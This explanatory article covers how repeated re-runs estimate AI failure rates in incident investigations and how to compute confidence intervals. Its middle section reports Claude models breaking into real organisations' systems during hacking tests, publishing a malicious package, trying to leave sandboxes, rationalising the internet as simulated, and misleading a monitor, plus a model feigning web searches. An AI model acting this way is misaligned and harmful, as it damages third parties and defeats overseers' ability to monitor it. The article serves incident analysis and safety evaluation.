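# Repeated sampling to estimate how often an AI model fails, as evidence in incident investigations

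## What does it mean to say that an AI model fails at a certain rate?

The failure rate of an AI model is the share of runs, under stated conditions, in which the model produces a defined failure, such as giving instructions for making a poison or deleting a database. Incident investigators estimate it by repeated sampling: they take the input that preceded the harm, run the model on it again many times, and count how often the failure recurs. Each of these runs is called a re-run, or resample. The method makes sense only because a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can return different answers to the same input. The transcript of an incident (the full record of prompts, outputs and tool results) therefore shows one of many ways the run could have gone.

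### One output is one draw

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The software around the model then draws a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. Temperature is a number T that divides the scores before the softmax, so that a token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T). A low temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high one spreads it more evenly across the vocabulary.

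Suppose a coding agent has run out of disk space and its next token can only be "ask", which leads to a question for the user, or "delete". Suppose also that "ask" scores 4 points higher. At T = 1, "delete" has a probability of 1/(1 + e⁴), or about 1 in 56. Lowering T to 0.5 doubles the effective gap, and the probability falls to about 1 in 3,000. At temperature zero, the software always takes the top-scoring token instead of drawing one at random, which is called greedy decoding, so "delete" should never appear.

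The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the probability of a failure is the sum of the probabilities of every output that would count as one. Nobody can list all of those outputs, so investigators estimate the probability by sampling repeatedly and counting the failures. A single token can matter even more in an agent run, because an early "delete" changes what the tools return and therefore everything that follows. A harmful output in an incident report is one sample from this process, which proves that the probability of failure was above zero but gives almost no information about how large it was.

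Raising the temperature makes a model's answers more varied, but it can raise, lower or barely change the failure rate. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), models named travel destinations in six settings, and the spread of answers rose with temperature in all six. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, ran a small Google model, Gemma 3N, repeatedly on safety-related prompts and found failures in about 5.5% of runs at temperature zero, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. In a later comparison of four models, three models' failure rates barely changed with temperature, while the rate for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B fell from about 8% at zero to about 3% at 0.8. A rate can fall because a higher temperature moves probability away from the most likely continuation, and sometimes that continuation is the failure.

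So a report of a failure rate should state the temperature used, and outside testers cannot always choose that temperature. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request to Claude Haiku 5.5 that sets the temperature can return an error.

### Why temperature zero does not give one answer

A single re-run at temperature zero doesn't settle what a model does with a prompt, even though greedy decoding should in theory remove chance. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) reports 1,000 runs of a large open model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature zero on the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". The runs, each 1,000 tokens long, produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the runs matched for the first 102 tokens and first differed at Feynman's birthplace, where 992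 runs continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

The cause is rounding. A computer stores numbers to a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0 instead of 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the model's sums run. Because batch size depends on how busy the server is, the same prompt can get slightly different token scores at noon and at midnight. This usually doesn't change the output, but when two tokens nearly tie for the highest score, a difference in the last digit can swap them, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, and the rest of the text can then differ.

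Thinking Machines Lab also tested the explanation directly by rewriting the arithmetic so that its order no longer depended on batch size. All 1,000 runs then produced identical output. The rewritten version was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 on a separate test batch of requests.

Later work shows that the effect appears easily but not consistently. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt through a smaller Qwen model, first alone and then in four kinds of batch. In a batch of 8 the output diverged at token 58, while the other three batches matched the solo run exactly. A test of one prompt shows that divergence can happen, but not how often. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du and Khan, 2026) kept the hardware the same and changed only the 16-bit format used to store numbers. Across six fairly small models and three benchmarks, this changed the greedy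 output for between 49% and 100% of prompts.

If "New York City" had been the harmful continuation, the model would have produced it in 8 of 1,000 runs at temperature zero, so a single re-run without it would have been no evidence against the transcript. Unlike the variation in ordinary sampling, variation at temperature zero depends partly on other users' traffic, which the investigator cannot see or control, so a quiet test server may not reproduce the frequencies of a busy one.

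### Failure rate and propensity

An investigator wants to know the model's propensity to fail, which is its underlying probability of failing under stated conditions. If k of n re-runs fail, the failure rate k/n estimates that propensity, much as 60 heads in 100 tosses gives an estimate of 60% for a coin's probability of landing heads. The estimate should come with a confidence interval, a range that allows for chance variation between samples.

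Researchers also use the word "propensity" more broadly. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any systematic tendency in a model's behaviour, such as risk aversion or flattery, as opposed to a capability, which is what the model can do. The paper places the tendency on a scale and infers its position from many test items, because a single summary rate changes with the mix of situations in the test. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends that approach to more traits and cites the European Union's code of practice for AI as one reason to measure propensities. An incident investigation usually needs something narrower, the probability of one defined failure, but an estimate of that probability also depends on the mix of situations in the test.

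"Stated conditions" covers the model version, the instructions it received, its tools and its temperature. The definition of the failure matters just as much. Broadwater compared Gemma with GPT-OSS on the same 90 prompts at temperature zero, with 9,000 outputs from each model, and scored those outputs under three definitions:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma | GPT-OSS | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
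| Harmful text only | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4 to 1 |
| Harmful text, or no refusal where the prompt called for one | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11 to 1 |
| Either of these, or gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 to 1 |

Not one output changed between the rows. Somebody who wanted Gemma to look eleven times worse than its rival, or only two and a half times worse, could pick the definition to suit. (The gibberish also accounts for most of GPT-OSS's 8% at temperature zero.)

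### One prompt, a set of prompts, and real use

Even with the failure defined and the settings fixed, people use "the failure rate" for three different quantities.

The narrowest failure rate is the rate on one exact prompt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the underlying probability the prompt's elicitation probability. They note that a single output shows only whether the model failed that time, while the probability can be anywhere from 0 to 1. Many prompts that look safe have a small but nonzero elicitation probability, which sampling each prompt once will nearly always miss.

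The failure rate over a set of prompts is a weighted average of the rates on the individual prompts, so the same overall rate can describe very different patterns of failure. If 100 equally weighted prompts have an overall rate of 1%, each might fail in 1% of runs, or one might fail every time and the other 99 never. Jones and colleagues found that risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the second possibility should be taken seriously. The rate also depends on who chose the prompts and how they weighted them, which needs separate treatment.

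The deployment rate is how often the failure occurs among real uses of the system. It is also an average over prompts, but weighted by how often users send each one. Safety tests usually estimate it poorly because testers choose prompts that are difficult or likely to cause trouble. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tried to get a better estimate in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, had a new model write the next reply, and counted misbehaviour in the replies. After the new model's release, they ran the same count on real traffic.

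Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the observed rates, which is good for events this rare. The largest error for one model, GPT-5.4, was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test set-up and the live system, more than to any change in what users asked. Using real conversations as test prompts was not enough to prevent these errors when the system around the model differed. Deployment rates also drift over time, and for the typical category of misbehaviour they varied more within the life of one model than from one model to the next.

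The three quantities can differ greatly for the same model, as in this invented example. Out of every million requests to an office assistant, 10 contain an ambiguous instruction to "clean up" a shared folder. The assistant deletes the wrong files on 10% of those requests and never does so on any others. The rate on the incident prompt is therefore 10%. A tester who builds a set of 100 prompts, half of them with the instruction, measures 5%. The deployment rate is one in a million. All three figures are correct, and any of them could appear in a headline.

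### One incident, two very different rates

We also can't infer a failure rate from knowing only that a failure happened. In an invented example, a small firm uses an internal tool 30 times, with a 1 in 10 chance of failure each time, and a public chatbot answers 3 million questions, with a 1 in a million chance of failure each time. Multiplying uses by the rate gives three expected failures for each product. If runs fail independently, an approximation that can break down, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the rate and n is the number of uses. That chance is 96% for the tool and 95% for the chatbot, so a report that "the AI did it once" fits either product about equally well.

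Re-running the incident prompts quickly distinguishes the two. A hundred fresh samples on the tool's prompt should produce about 10 failures, and the chance of seeing none is roughly 1 in 38,000. A hundred samples on the chatbot's prompt will almost certainly produce none. If the chatbot's failures had instead been concentrated in a few prompts, like the "clean up" instruction, re-running the incident prompt would have shown that too, because the failure rate would have been far above one in a million.

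In mid-2025 ChatGPT was handling more than 2.5 billion prompts a day, according to OpenAI figures in Madhyamam's *ChatGPT handles over 2.5 billion prompts daily*, and CTV News reported that OpenAI has since passed a billion active users. At that rate, a failure that occurs once in a million prompts would happen about 2,500 times a day. A test of 1,000 prompts before release would have had about one chance in a thousand of catching it.

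### What an accident board would want with a rate

An accident investigation board is a public body that works out why a crash or similar disaster happened, so that it does not happen again. The usual model is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which by law must establish "the facts, circumstances, and cause or probable cause" of an accident (statute text on GovInfo). NTSB's *The Investigative Process* describes how its staff gather and analyse evidence. The board's five members then vote on the probable cause (NTSB, 2024), which is the board's formal statement of what most likely caused the accident. Christopher Hart, a former chairman, stressed in a presentation that the board does not determine blame or liability, and that its main product is safety recommendations. In an AI incident, failure rates could help such a board both identify the probable cause and decide what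 to recommend. If a model deletes files in 4 of 10 re-runs with a certain instruction in the prompt and in none of several hundred without it, the instruction is a strong candidate for the probable cause, and rewriting it is an obvious recommendation. If the failure occurs once in a million runs whatever the prompt, a new prompt will not help much, and the board would do better to ask why one bad output could delete anything.

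## What did re-running the models show about the Claude incidents of 2026?

The fullest published example of the method is Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, released on September 9, 2026. It concerns four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems while being tested on their hacking ability. Anthropic had described three of them in July, mainly from reading the transcripts. By September, its researchers had re-run the models many times and taken back part of the July account.

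### The four incidents

In each test the model had to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data, an exercise known as capture the flag. A configuration mistake left the test environment, which an outside company had built, connected to the internet, although the prompts stated that the models had no internet access. No prompt specified which systems were off limits. Anthropic ran the tests without the safeguards that normally block hacking, as is standard for tests of this kind.

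Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details that leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly the same as its fictional target's. An internal research model lost its target when the exercise shut the machine down, searched for it online, and broke into an unrelated system. It stopped after recognising a real company's name. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered a third party's machine after trying and failing to abandon an exercise it could no longer complete. The researchers found that case late and left it out of the replay experiments.

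Such runs were rare. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026, Anthropic counted six of them among 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. This first search missed a set of transcripts that included the Opus 4.6 run. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. The one-in-23,500 rate is an average over many exercises and models, and many of the runs may never have come near the situations that led to the incidents. Failure rates were far higher in re-runs that started from those situations.

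### How the re-runs worked

Most of the experiments were prefix replays. The researchers kept an incident's transcript up to a chosen point and sampled what the model did next. Usually they edited the transcript first, for example by changing a tool result so that the internet looked more real, adding a message from the user, or writing the opening words of the model's next piece of reasoning (a prefill). If the failure rate then differs from the rate in unedited replays by more than chance would explain, the edit caused the difference. In replays of several turns, another Claude model simulated the outside systems and supplied the tool results. A language model judged whether the harmful action had occurred.

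In other replays, the researchers gave the same transcripts to different Claude models. This shows what another model would do from the same position, but not whether it would have reached that position. To study that, they built full re-enactments, in which each model started a similar exercise from the beginning in a simulated environment.

### Mythos 5 and the signs of a real internet

In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. If that belief was sincere and explained the model's actions, evidence against it should have made the model more cautious. Anthropic tested this at two points, when the model was still exploring the systems it could reach and when it was about to commit to publishing the package. At each point, the researchers added technical details suggesting either a real or a fake internet, then sampled five turns.

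At the later point, evidence that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model wrote in its reasoning that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But the model acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, much the same as without the evidence. At the earlier point, it did so in between 74% and 89% of replays, whichever evidence it saw. When the researchers added a line to a tool result stating outright that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica, the model never continued on its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead.

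The company concluded that awareness of possible harm was not enough to deter the model. The results also fit a slightly different account. A model can say that a target might be real while thinking that it probably isn't, carry on, and still stop when a tool result removes the doubt. In that case its belief did affect its actions, but it was willing to run a considerable risk of harming strangers. It's also unclear how much the added evidence changed the model's beliefs. When the researchers ended replays by asking whether its actions might affect real people or systems, the model acknowledged that they might in 10% of cases without the extra evidence and 17% with it, and the error bars overlapped.

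Another test points more directly to biased reasoning. The researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident on its own, and the copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly reached that conclusion for only about 1% of actions. So the model could recognise the signs of a real internet, but the context it was working in kept it from doing so. Part of the gap is reasonable, because the model's prompt during the incident said there was no internet access, and the copies had no such prompt.

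The researchers also tried reminding the model of the rules. They inserted a user message stating that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and varied how many of the model's turns came between the message and the point where sampling began:

| Position of the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| Immediately before | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
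| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a model continues with something because it has already been doing it, and found the same pattern in the other two incidents. In the tests of earlier reminders, however, the turns after the reminder seem to come from the recorded incident, in which nobody had sent one, so the model saw a history in which it had already ignored the instruction. A user who really sent the reminder three turns earlier might well have stopped most runs immediately. The 40% figure is for a model that has apparently disobeyed for three turns, so it doesn't measure the effect of a slightly earlier warning.

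### Opus 4.7 and permission

Opus 4.7's reasoning said openly that its target was a real company, so the researchers expected further signs of reality to make no difference. They were right. The model engaged with the company's systems in 69% of unedited replays, and in 67% when the transcript included a registration record showing that the business was years old. (The percentages in this experiment all fit 48 replays per condition, which would make the difference a single replay.)

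Signs that the model lacked permission greatly reduced the rate. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut it to 23%, and almost all of the remaining cases involved reading pages or data. With the banner, attempts to change data, get around a login or scan the system fell from 21% to 2%. A firmer prohibition in a user message ended all contact with the company.

In July, Anthropic had already guessed that a prompt with clear limits would probably have kept the models off the internet. The replays support that kind of remedy much better than the transcript alone does, because they show the behaviour changing when the instruction changes.

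### The retreat that rarely happened again

The research model was the newest of the three, and in July the company had found it somewhat reassuring that the model stopped on its own after identifying its target as real. In September the researchers restarted the model from that point and let it take up to ten actions. It backed off in only 5.5% of replays, so the original outcome was apparently lucky.

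They then edited the transcript to see what the retreat depended on:

| Change to the transcript | Replays with a retreat within ten actions |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Details of the real company made to look fictional | 0% |
| Reasoning begins with a neutral statement | 14% |
| Reasoning begins by calling the environment simulated | 0% |
| Reasoning begins by calling the environment real | 100% |

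The retreat rate with the neutral statement was 14%, more than double the rate without it, so putting any words into the model's reasoning may affect the result. The 100% rate should therefore be compared with 14%, which still leaves a very large effect.

Anthropic noted that a low rate of stopping at one point doesn't mean the model would have continued forever. If each stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. If its decisions are strongly correlated, so that a run that continues once tends to keep going, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth, and it can't find out from replays of ten actions.

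The model's earlier mistake was more typical of it. Before attacking anything, it spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. When the researchers replayed that stretch, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time.

The researchers also tested a simple remedy by rewriting the instructions so that the model could end the task without penalty if its environment had broken. In replays from the point where its target disappeared, the model always gave up within four turns. In replays from the later point where it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns 40% of the time. Someone reading the original transcript might have thought of this remedy but couldn't have seen whether it worked, since that run offered no such exit.

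### Other models in the same position

The researchers also gave the three transcripts to newer models, stopping each one just before the harmful step. The table shows roughly how often each model did not go ahead on its next turn:

| Where the replay began | Model in the incident | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 commits to publishing the package | 23% | 100% | 85% |
| The research model turns to neighbouring systems | near 0% | near 0% | 75% |
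| Opus 4.7 finds the real company | 17% | 48% | 82% |

Opus 5 looked perfectly safe on the first transcript but did very badly on the second, so an average over the three transcripts would not describe its behaviour on either. Mythos 5.1 did well on all three, but even it was unreliable once an attack was well under way. In replays that started from the point where the research model had backed off, Mythos 5.1 did the same only about 14% of the time, and most of the other models never did.

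Anthropic warns that these replays are a poor guide to how a newer model tends to behave, because they present another model's actions as the newer model's own and sample only one turn. Each transcript was also included because the original model failed in it, so comparisons on these transcripts are likely to favor the other models.

The failure rate here also depends on how failure is defined. In these single-turn replays, Mythos 5 went ahead about 77% of the time from the point where it committed to its plan. The earlier experiment started from the same point but counted actions outside the exercise over five turns, and the rate without added evidence was about 45%.

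### Starting again from the beginning

The re-enactments used an automated auditor that Anthropic also uses to test models before release. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the auditor has an investigator model that sets up a scenario, plays the user, simulates tool results, and can rewind a conversation to try something else. A separate model judges what the tested model did.

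In the capture-the-flag scenario, the only solution lay outside the permitted systems, on a realistic but simulated internet. A run counted as a failure if the model took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system or deceiving a person. Mythos 5 failed in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Anthropic gives the number of runs as 150, which must mean 150 for each model, because 50 runs each could not produce 31% or 33%. Mythos 5 therefore failed in 123 runs, and the figures for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 differ by only a few runs.

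A second scenario set coding tasks that the models could not complete without probing or breaking out of a sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. The results for all eight models were:

| Model | Severely harmful action in capture the flag | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
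| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

In July the company had suggested that more advanced models might respond more appropriately, but warned that more tests were needed. The sandbox results roughly fit that idea, but the capture-the-flag results don't. Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company in four runs, failed less often in the re-enactment than either Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1. The newer models look much improved mainly because the comparison is with Mythos 5, which did far worse than every other model.

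A third scenario imitated parts of a July incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. None of the eight models carried out the attack. A version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its training tasks carried it out in 38% of runs, which shows that the scenario could produce the failure.

The capture-the-flag rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give, since the auditor actively tries to draw out bad behaviour. Nobody knows how often real users set a model an impossible task with unclear limits. For a rough comparison, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports on an exercise with a live internet connection at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations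 in 9 of 43 runs (21%), compared with 82% in the re-enactment. The exercises and the definitions of failure differ, so the gap can't be attributed to the auditor alone, but the rate was higher in the re-enactment, as expected.

A harder problem is that the re-enactment was a simulation, and no simulation can directly test whether a model would mistake the real internet for a fake one. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, its reasoning treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but took the people or organisations for bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after describing the environment as a simulation. That conclusion was a serious mistake in the Mythos 5 incident but correct in the re-enactment, so a harmful action in the re-enactment may mean only that the model recognised the simulation.

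The same difficulty affects later tests. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how awareness of being tested changes the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, nobody can convert their 31% and 33% into rates on the real internet.

The graders may also have made errors. Anthropic's researchers read the outputs that the graders flagged but could not check every decision, and they trust comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates. Those comparisons hold up if a grader errs equally often in each condition, but a test of the company's monitoring suggests that it might not. A monitor flagged about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 transcript when the model's reasoning was included, and about 50% when it was removed. The model's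 statements about a simulation had misled the monitor too, and they could mislead a grader in the same way.

### How the finding changed

In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model in a test. The prompts had ruled out internet access, so the models arguably had good reason to think that what they found was simulated. The company cautioned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison, but it still gave the research model's retreat as one reason for cautious optimism.

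In September Anthropic named two alignment failures: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. The company also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

This change came only partly from re-running the models. The researchers had also analysed the models' written reasoning more thoroughly, questioned the models at different points in the transcripts and examined their internal activity. They say they trust the written reasoning and the answers to questions most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. But the new view of the research model's retreat is based almost entirely on replays, because they could not tell from a single transcript how rare it was.

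Anthropic still calls the configuration error the proximate cause, and it believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, a news report on the September assessment, also emphasises the supply chain for evaluations. An accident board could accept both explanations, since a closed connection would have prevented these break-ins and the instructions identified in the replays would probably have made them less likely. Anthropic has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an AI evaluation organisation.

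## How many re-runs are needed, and what interval should be reported?

Anthropic's 82% failure rate for Mythos 5 came from 123 failures in 150 re-enacted runs. Another 150 runs would probably have given a slightly different count, and a confidence interval shows how far from 82% the model's true failure rate could plausibly be. The interval is simple to calculate if every run has the same probability of failure, no run affects another, and the grader is reliable. Real tests often break these conditions, which can make the interval much too narrow. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) found this problem with test questions that share a source.

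### What chance does to a count

Call the propensity p and the number of runs n. The binomial formula gives the probability of exactly k failures:

P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The part after the brackets is the probability of one particular sequence of k failures and n − k successes, and the term in brackets is the number of such sequences. On average, the observed rate k/n equals p for any n. Its standard deviation, which measures how far it typically is from p, is √(p(1 − p)/n). Because n is under a square root, halving the standard deviation takes four times as many runs.

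If a failure has a 1% chance of occurring on each run, 100 runs have a 37% chance of producing no failures, a 37% chance of producing exactly one, and a 26% chance of producing two or more. Three investigators could therefore run the same test correctly and report rates of 0%, 1% and 2%.

### Three ways to calculate the interval

The textbook interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, calculated using the observed rate in place of the unknown p. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results follow a bell-shaped "normal" curve. 95% of that curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. Miller (2024) recommended this method in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, when few published evaluations of language models had error bars. For 123 failures in 150 runs, the method gives an interval of 75.9% to 88.1%.

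The textbook interval is unreliable when the failure rate is near 0%. If a test has no failures, the estimated standard deviation is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the model never fails. If the true rate is 1% and the test has 100 runs, a 95% interval calculated this way contains the true rate only 63% of the time, mostly because 37% of such tests have no failures. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated evaluations with true rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and found that textbook intervals from 100 results contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. That average overstates how well the method works for investigators, because the failures that interest them are often rare.

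Wilson's method, from 1927, fixes most of this by working out the standard deviation from each candidate value of p instead of from the observed rate. It keeps every p that satisfies

(k/n − p)² ≤ 1.96² × p(1 − p)/n

Suppose 100 runs had no failures. If p were 3%, the standard deviation would be 1.7 points, so an observed rate of 0% would be only 1.8 standard deviations away, and 3% stays in the interval. If p were 4%, the distance would be just over 2 standard deviations, so 4% is out. Solving the inequality gives both limits at once, with r for the observed rate k/n and z for 1.96:

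[r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The Clopper–Pearson method, from 1934, calculates an interval without using the normal curve. If a test produces k failures, the upper limit is the failure rate at which k or fewer would occur in only 2.5% of tests, and the lower limit is the rate at which k or more would. The interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but it is usually wider than 95% coverage requires.

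| Result | Textbook | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 123 failures in 150 runs | 75.9% to 88.1% | 75.1% to 87.3% | 74.9% to 87.8% |
| 1 failure in 100 runs | −1.0% to 3.0% | 0.2% to 5.4% | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| No failures in 100 runs | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 3.6% |

The choice between Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals hardly matters for the Mythos 5 result, but it does matter for rare failures. With a true failure rate of 1% and 100 runs, 95% Wilson intervals contain the true rate 92% of the time and 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals 98%. Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson because its coverage is close to 95% on average and its intervals are shorter. That's sensible for research, but an investigator who expects a hostile expert to check the figures has good reason to choose Clopper–Pearson, since its coverage is guaranteed to be at least 95% whatever the true rate is.

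With both methods, 95% means that if the whole test were repeated many times, at least or about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate, depending on the method. People often misread it as the probability that this particular interval contains the true rate. A Bayesian interval can be read that way, but it needs a prior, a statement of how plausible each rate was before the test. Bowyer and colleagues suggest a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. This is an odd starting point for a failure that everyone expects to be rare, but the prior makes little difference to the interval after a few hundred runs.

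Whichever interval they choose, investigators should also publish k and n so that others can recalculate it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined nine safety disclosures from AI developers and found only one result with both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact total. Even exact counts can mislead if the unit is unclear. Anthropic reported in its model card for Claude 2 that 4 of 328 prompts produced harmful responses, but it had sampled five responses per prompt. The interval for the share of prompts that produced a harmful response is 0.3% to 3.1%, but outsiders cannot calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which is what a user would experience.

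### When no run fails

If a model fails at rate p, the chance that n runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. When all n runs pass, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, because any higher rate would produce that result less than 5% of the time. For all but small n, this limit is very close to 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three. The upper limit is about 3% after a hundred runs without a failure and about 0.3% after a thousand.

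The rule can also be used to find how many clean runs are needed to rule out failure rates above a given level. Kaur gives the exact numbers as 299 runs for a rate of 1 in 100, 2,995 for 1 in 1,000 and 29,956 for 1 in 10,000.

The rule of three puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side, which is reasonable when the only question is how high the rate could be. The two-sided intervals in the table above split that risk between both sides, so the upper Clopper–Pearson limit after no failures in n runs is about 3.7/n. A report should state which version it uses.

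Common safety tests are far too small to detect rare failures reliably. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Kaur calculates that a model that produces harmful text once in 1,000 attempts would get through a test of that size without a failure 59% of the time. A report of that clean result should give an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1 in 174.

### Choosing the number of runs in advance

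If some runs fail, the number needed depends on how precise the estimate has to be. The table gives approximate numbers for a 95% margin of error, stated as a fraction of the true rate. For example, "within a fifth" of a 10% rate means 8% to 12%. The second column gives the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

| True rate | At least one failure | Within half | Within a fifth | Within a tenth |
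|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 15 | 100 | 400 |
| 10% | 29 | 140 | 860 | 3,500 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,500 | 9,500 | 38,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 15,000 | 96,000 | 380,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 150,000 | 960,000 | 3.8 million |

The last three columns come from the textbook formula n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m², where m is the margin. When failures are rare, precision depends mainly on the number of failures observed, not the number of runs. About 15 failures give the rate to within half its value, about 100 to within a fifth, and about 400 to within a tenth. An investigator doesn't know the true rate beforehand, so it is sensible to start with a small pilot. If 50 runs produce 5 failures, the 10% row is roughly the right one.

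Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce variation between runs, because doing so can change the failure rate itself and leave the investigator with a precise estimate of the wrong rate.

Short prompts are cheap to re-run. In 2026 Broadwater put the cost of generating and grading 11,250 short answers at about 95 cents, so 30,000 clean runs would cost a few dollars. Long agent runs with tools and simulated websites cost far more, which is probably one reason Anthropic stopped at 150 re-enactments per model.

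### An interval for the difference between two rates

Investigators often want to know whether a change, such as a new instruction, affected the failure rate. The observed difference in failure rates needs its own interval. If that interval includes zero, the test hasn't shown which version fails more often.

The textbook version adds the two variances, so the margin is 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n + b(1 − b)/m), where a and b are the observed rates and n and m the numbers of runs. By this formula the 2-point gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in the capture-the-flag re-enactments has a margin of about 11 points either way. For small samples and rare failures the formula inherits the problems of the single-rate version, and a method that Newcombe published in 1998 works better. It starts from the Wilson interval for each rate and combines the distances:

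lower limit = (a − b) − √((a − lower limit of a)² + (upper limit of b − b)²)

upper limit = (a − b) + √((upper limit of a − a)² + (b − lower limit of b)²)

*PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how language models adapt to a user's state, reports 6 safety failures in 72 cases (8.3%) with an added feature it calls orchestration and 1 in 72 (1.4%) without it. The Wilson intervals are 3.9% to 17.0% and 0.2% to 7.5%. The difference is 6.9 points, with a lower limit of 6.9 − √(4.5² + 6.1²), or about −0.6 points, and an upper limit of 15.7 points. This interval just includes zero even though there were six times as many failures with orchestration, so the paper is right to treat the result as a lead to follow up.

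For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates a and b, each version needs about 7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)]/(a − b)² runs. If the true rates were 8.3% and 1.4%, that would be about 150 cases for each version, roughly twice the number in that test.

Checking only whether the two separate intervals overlap, a common shortcut, can miss real differences. If one version fails in 30 of 100 runs and another in 17 of 100, the Wilson intervals are 22% to 40% and 11% to 26%, which overlap. But the interval for the difference is 1 to 24 percentage points, which is evidence that the second version fails less often.

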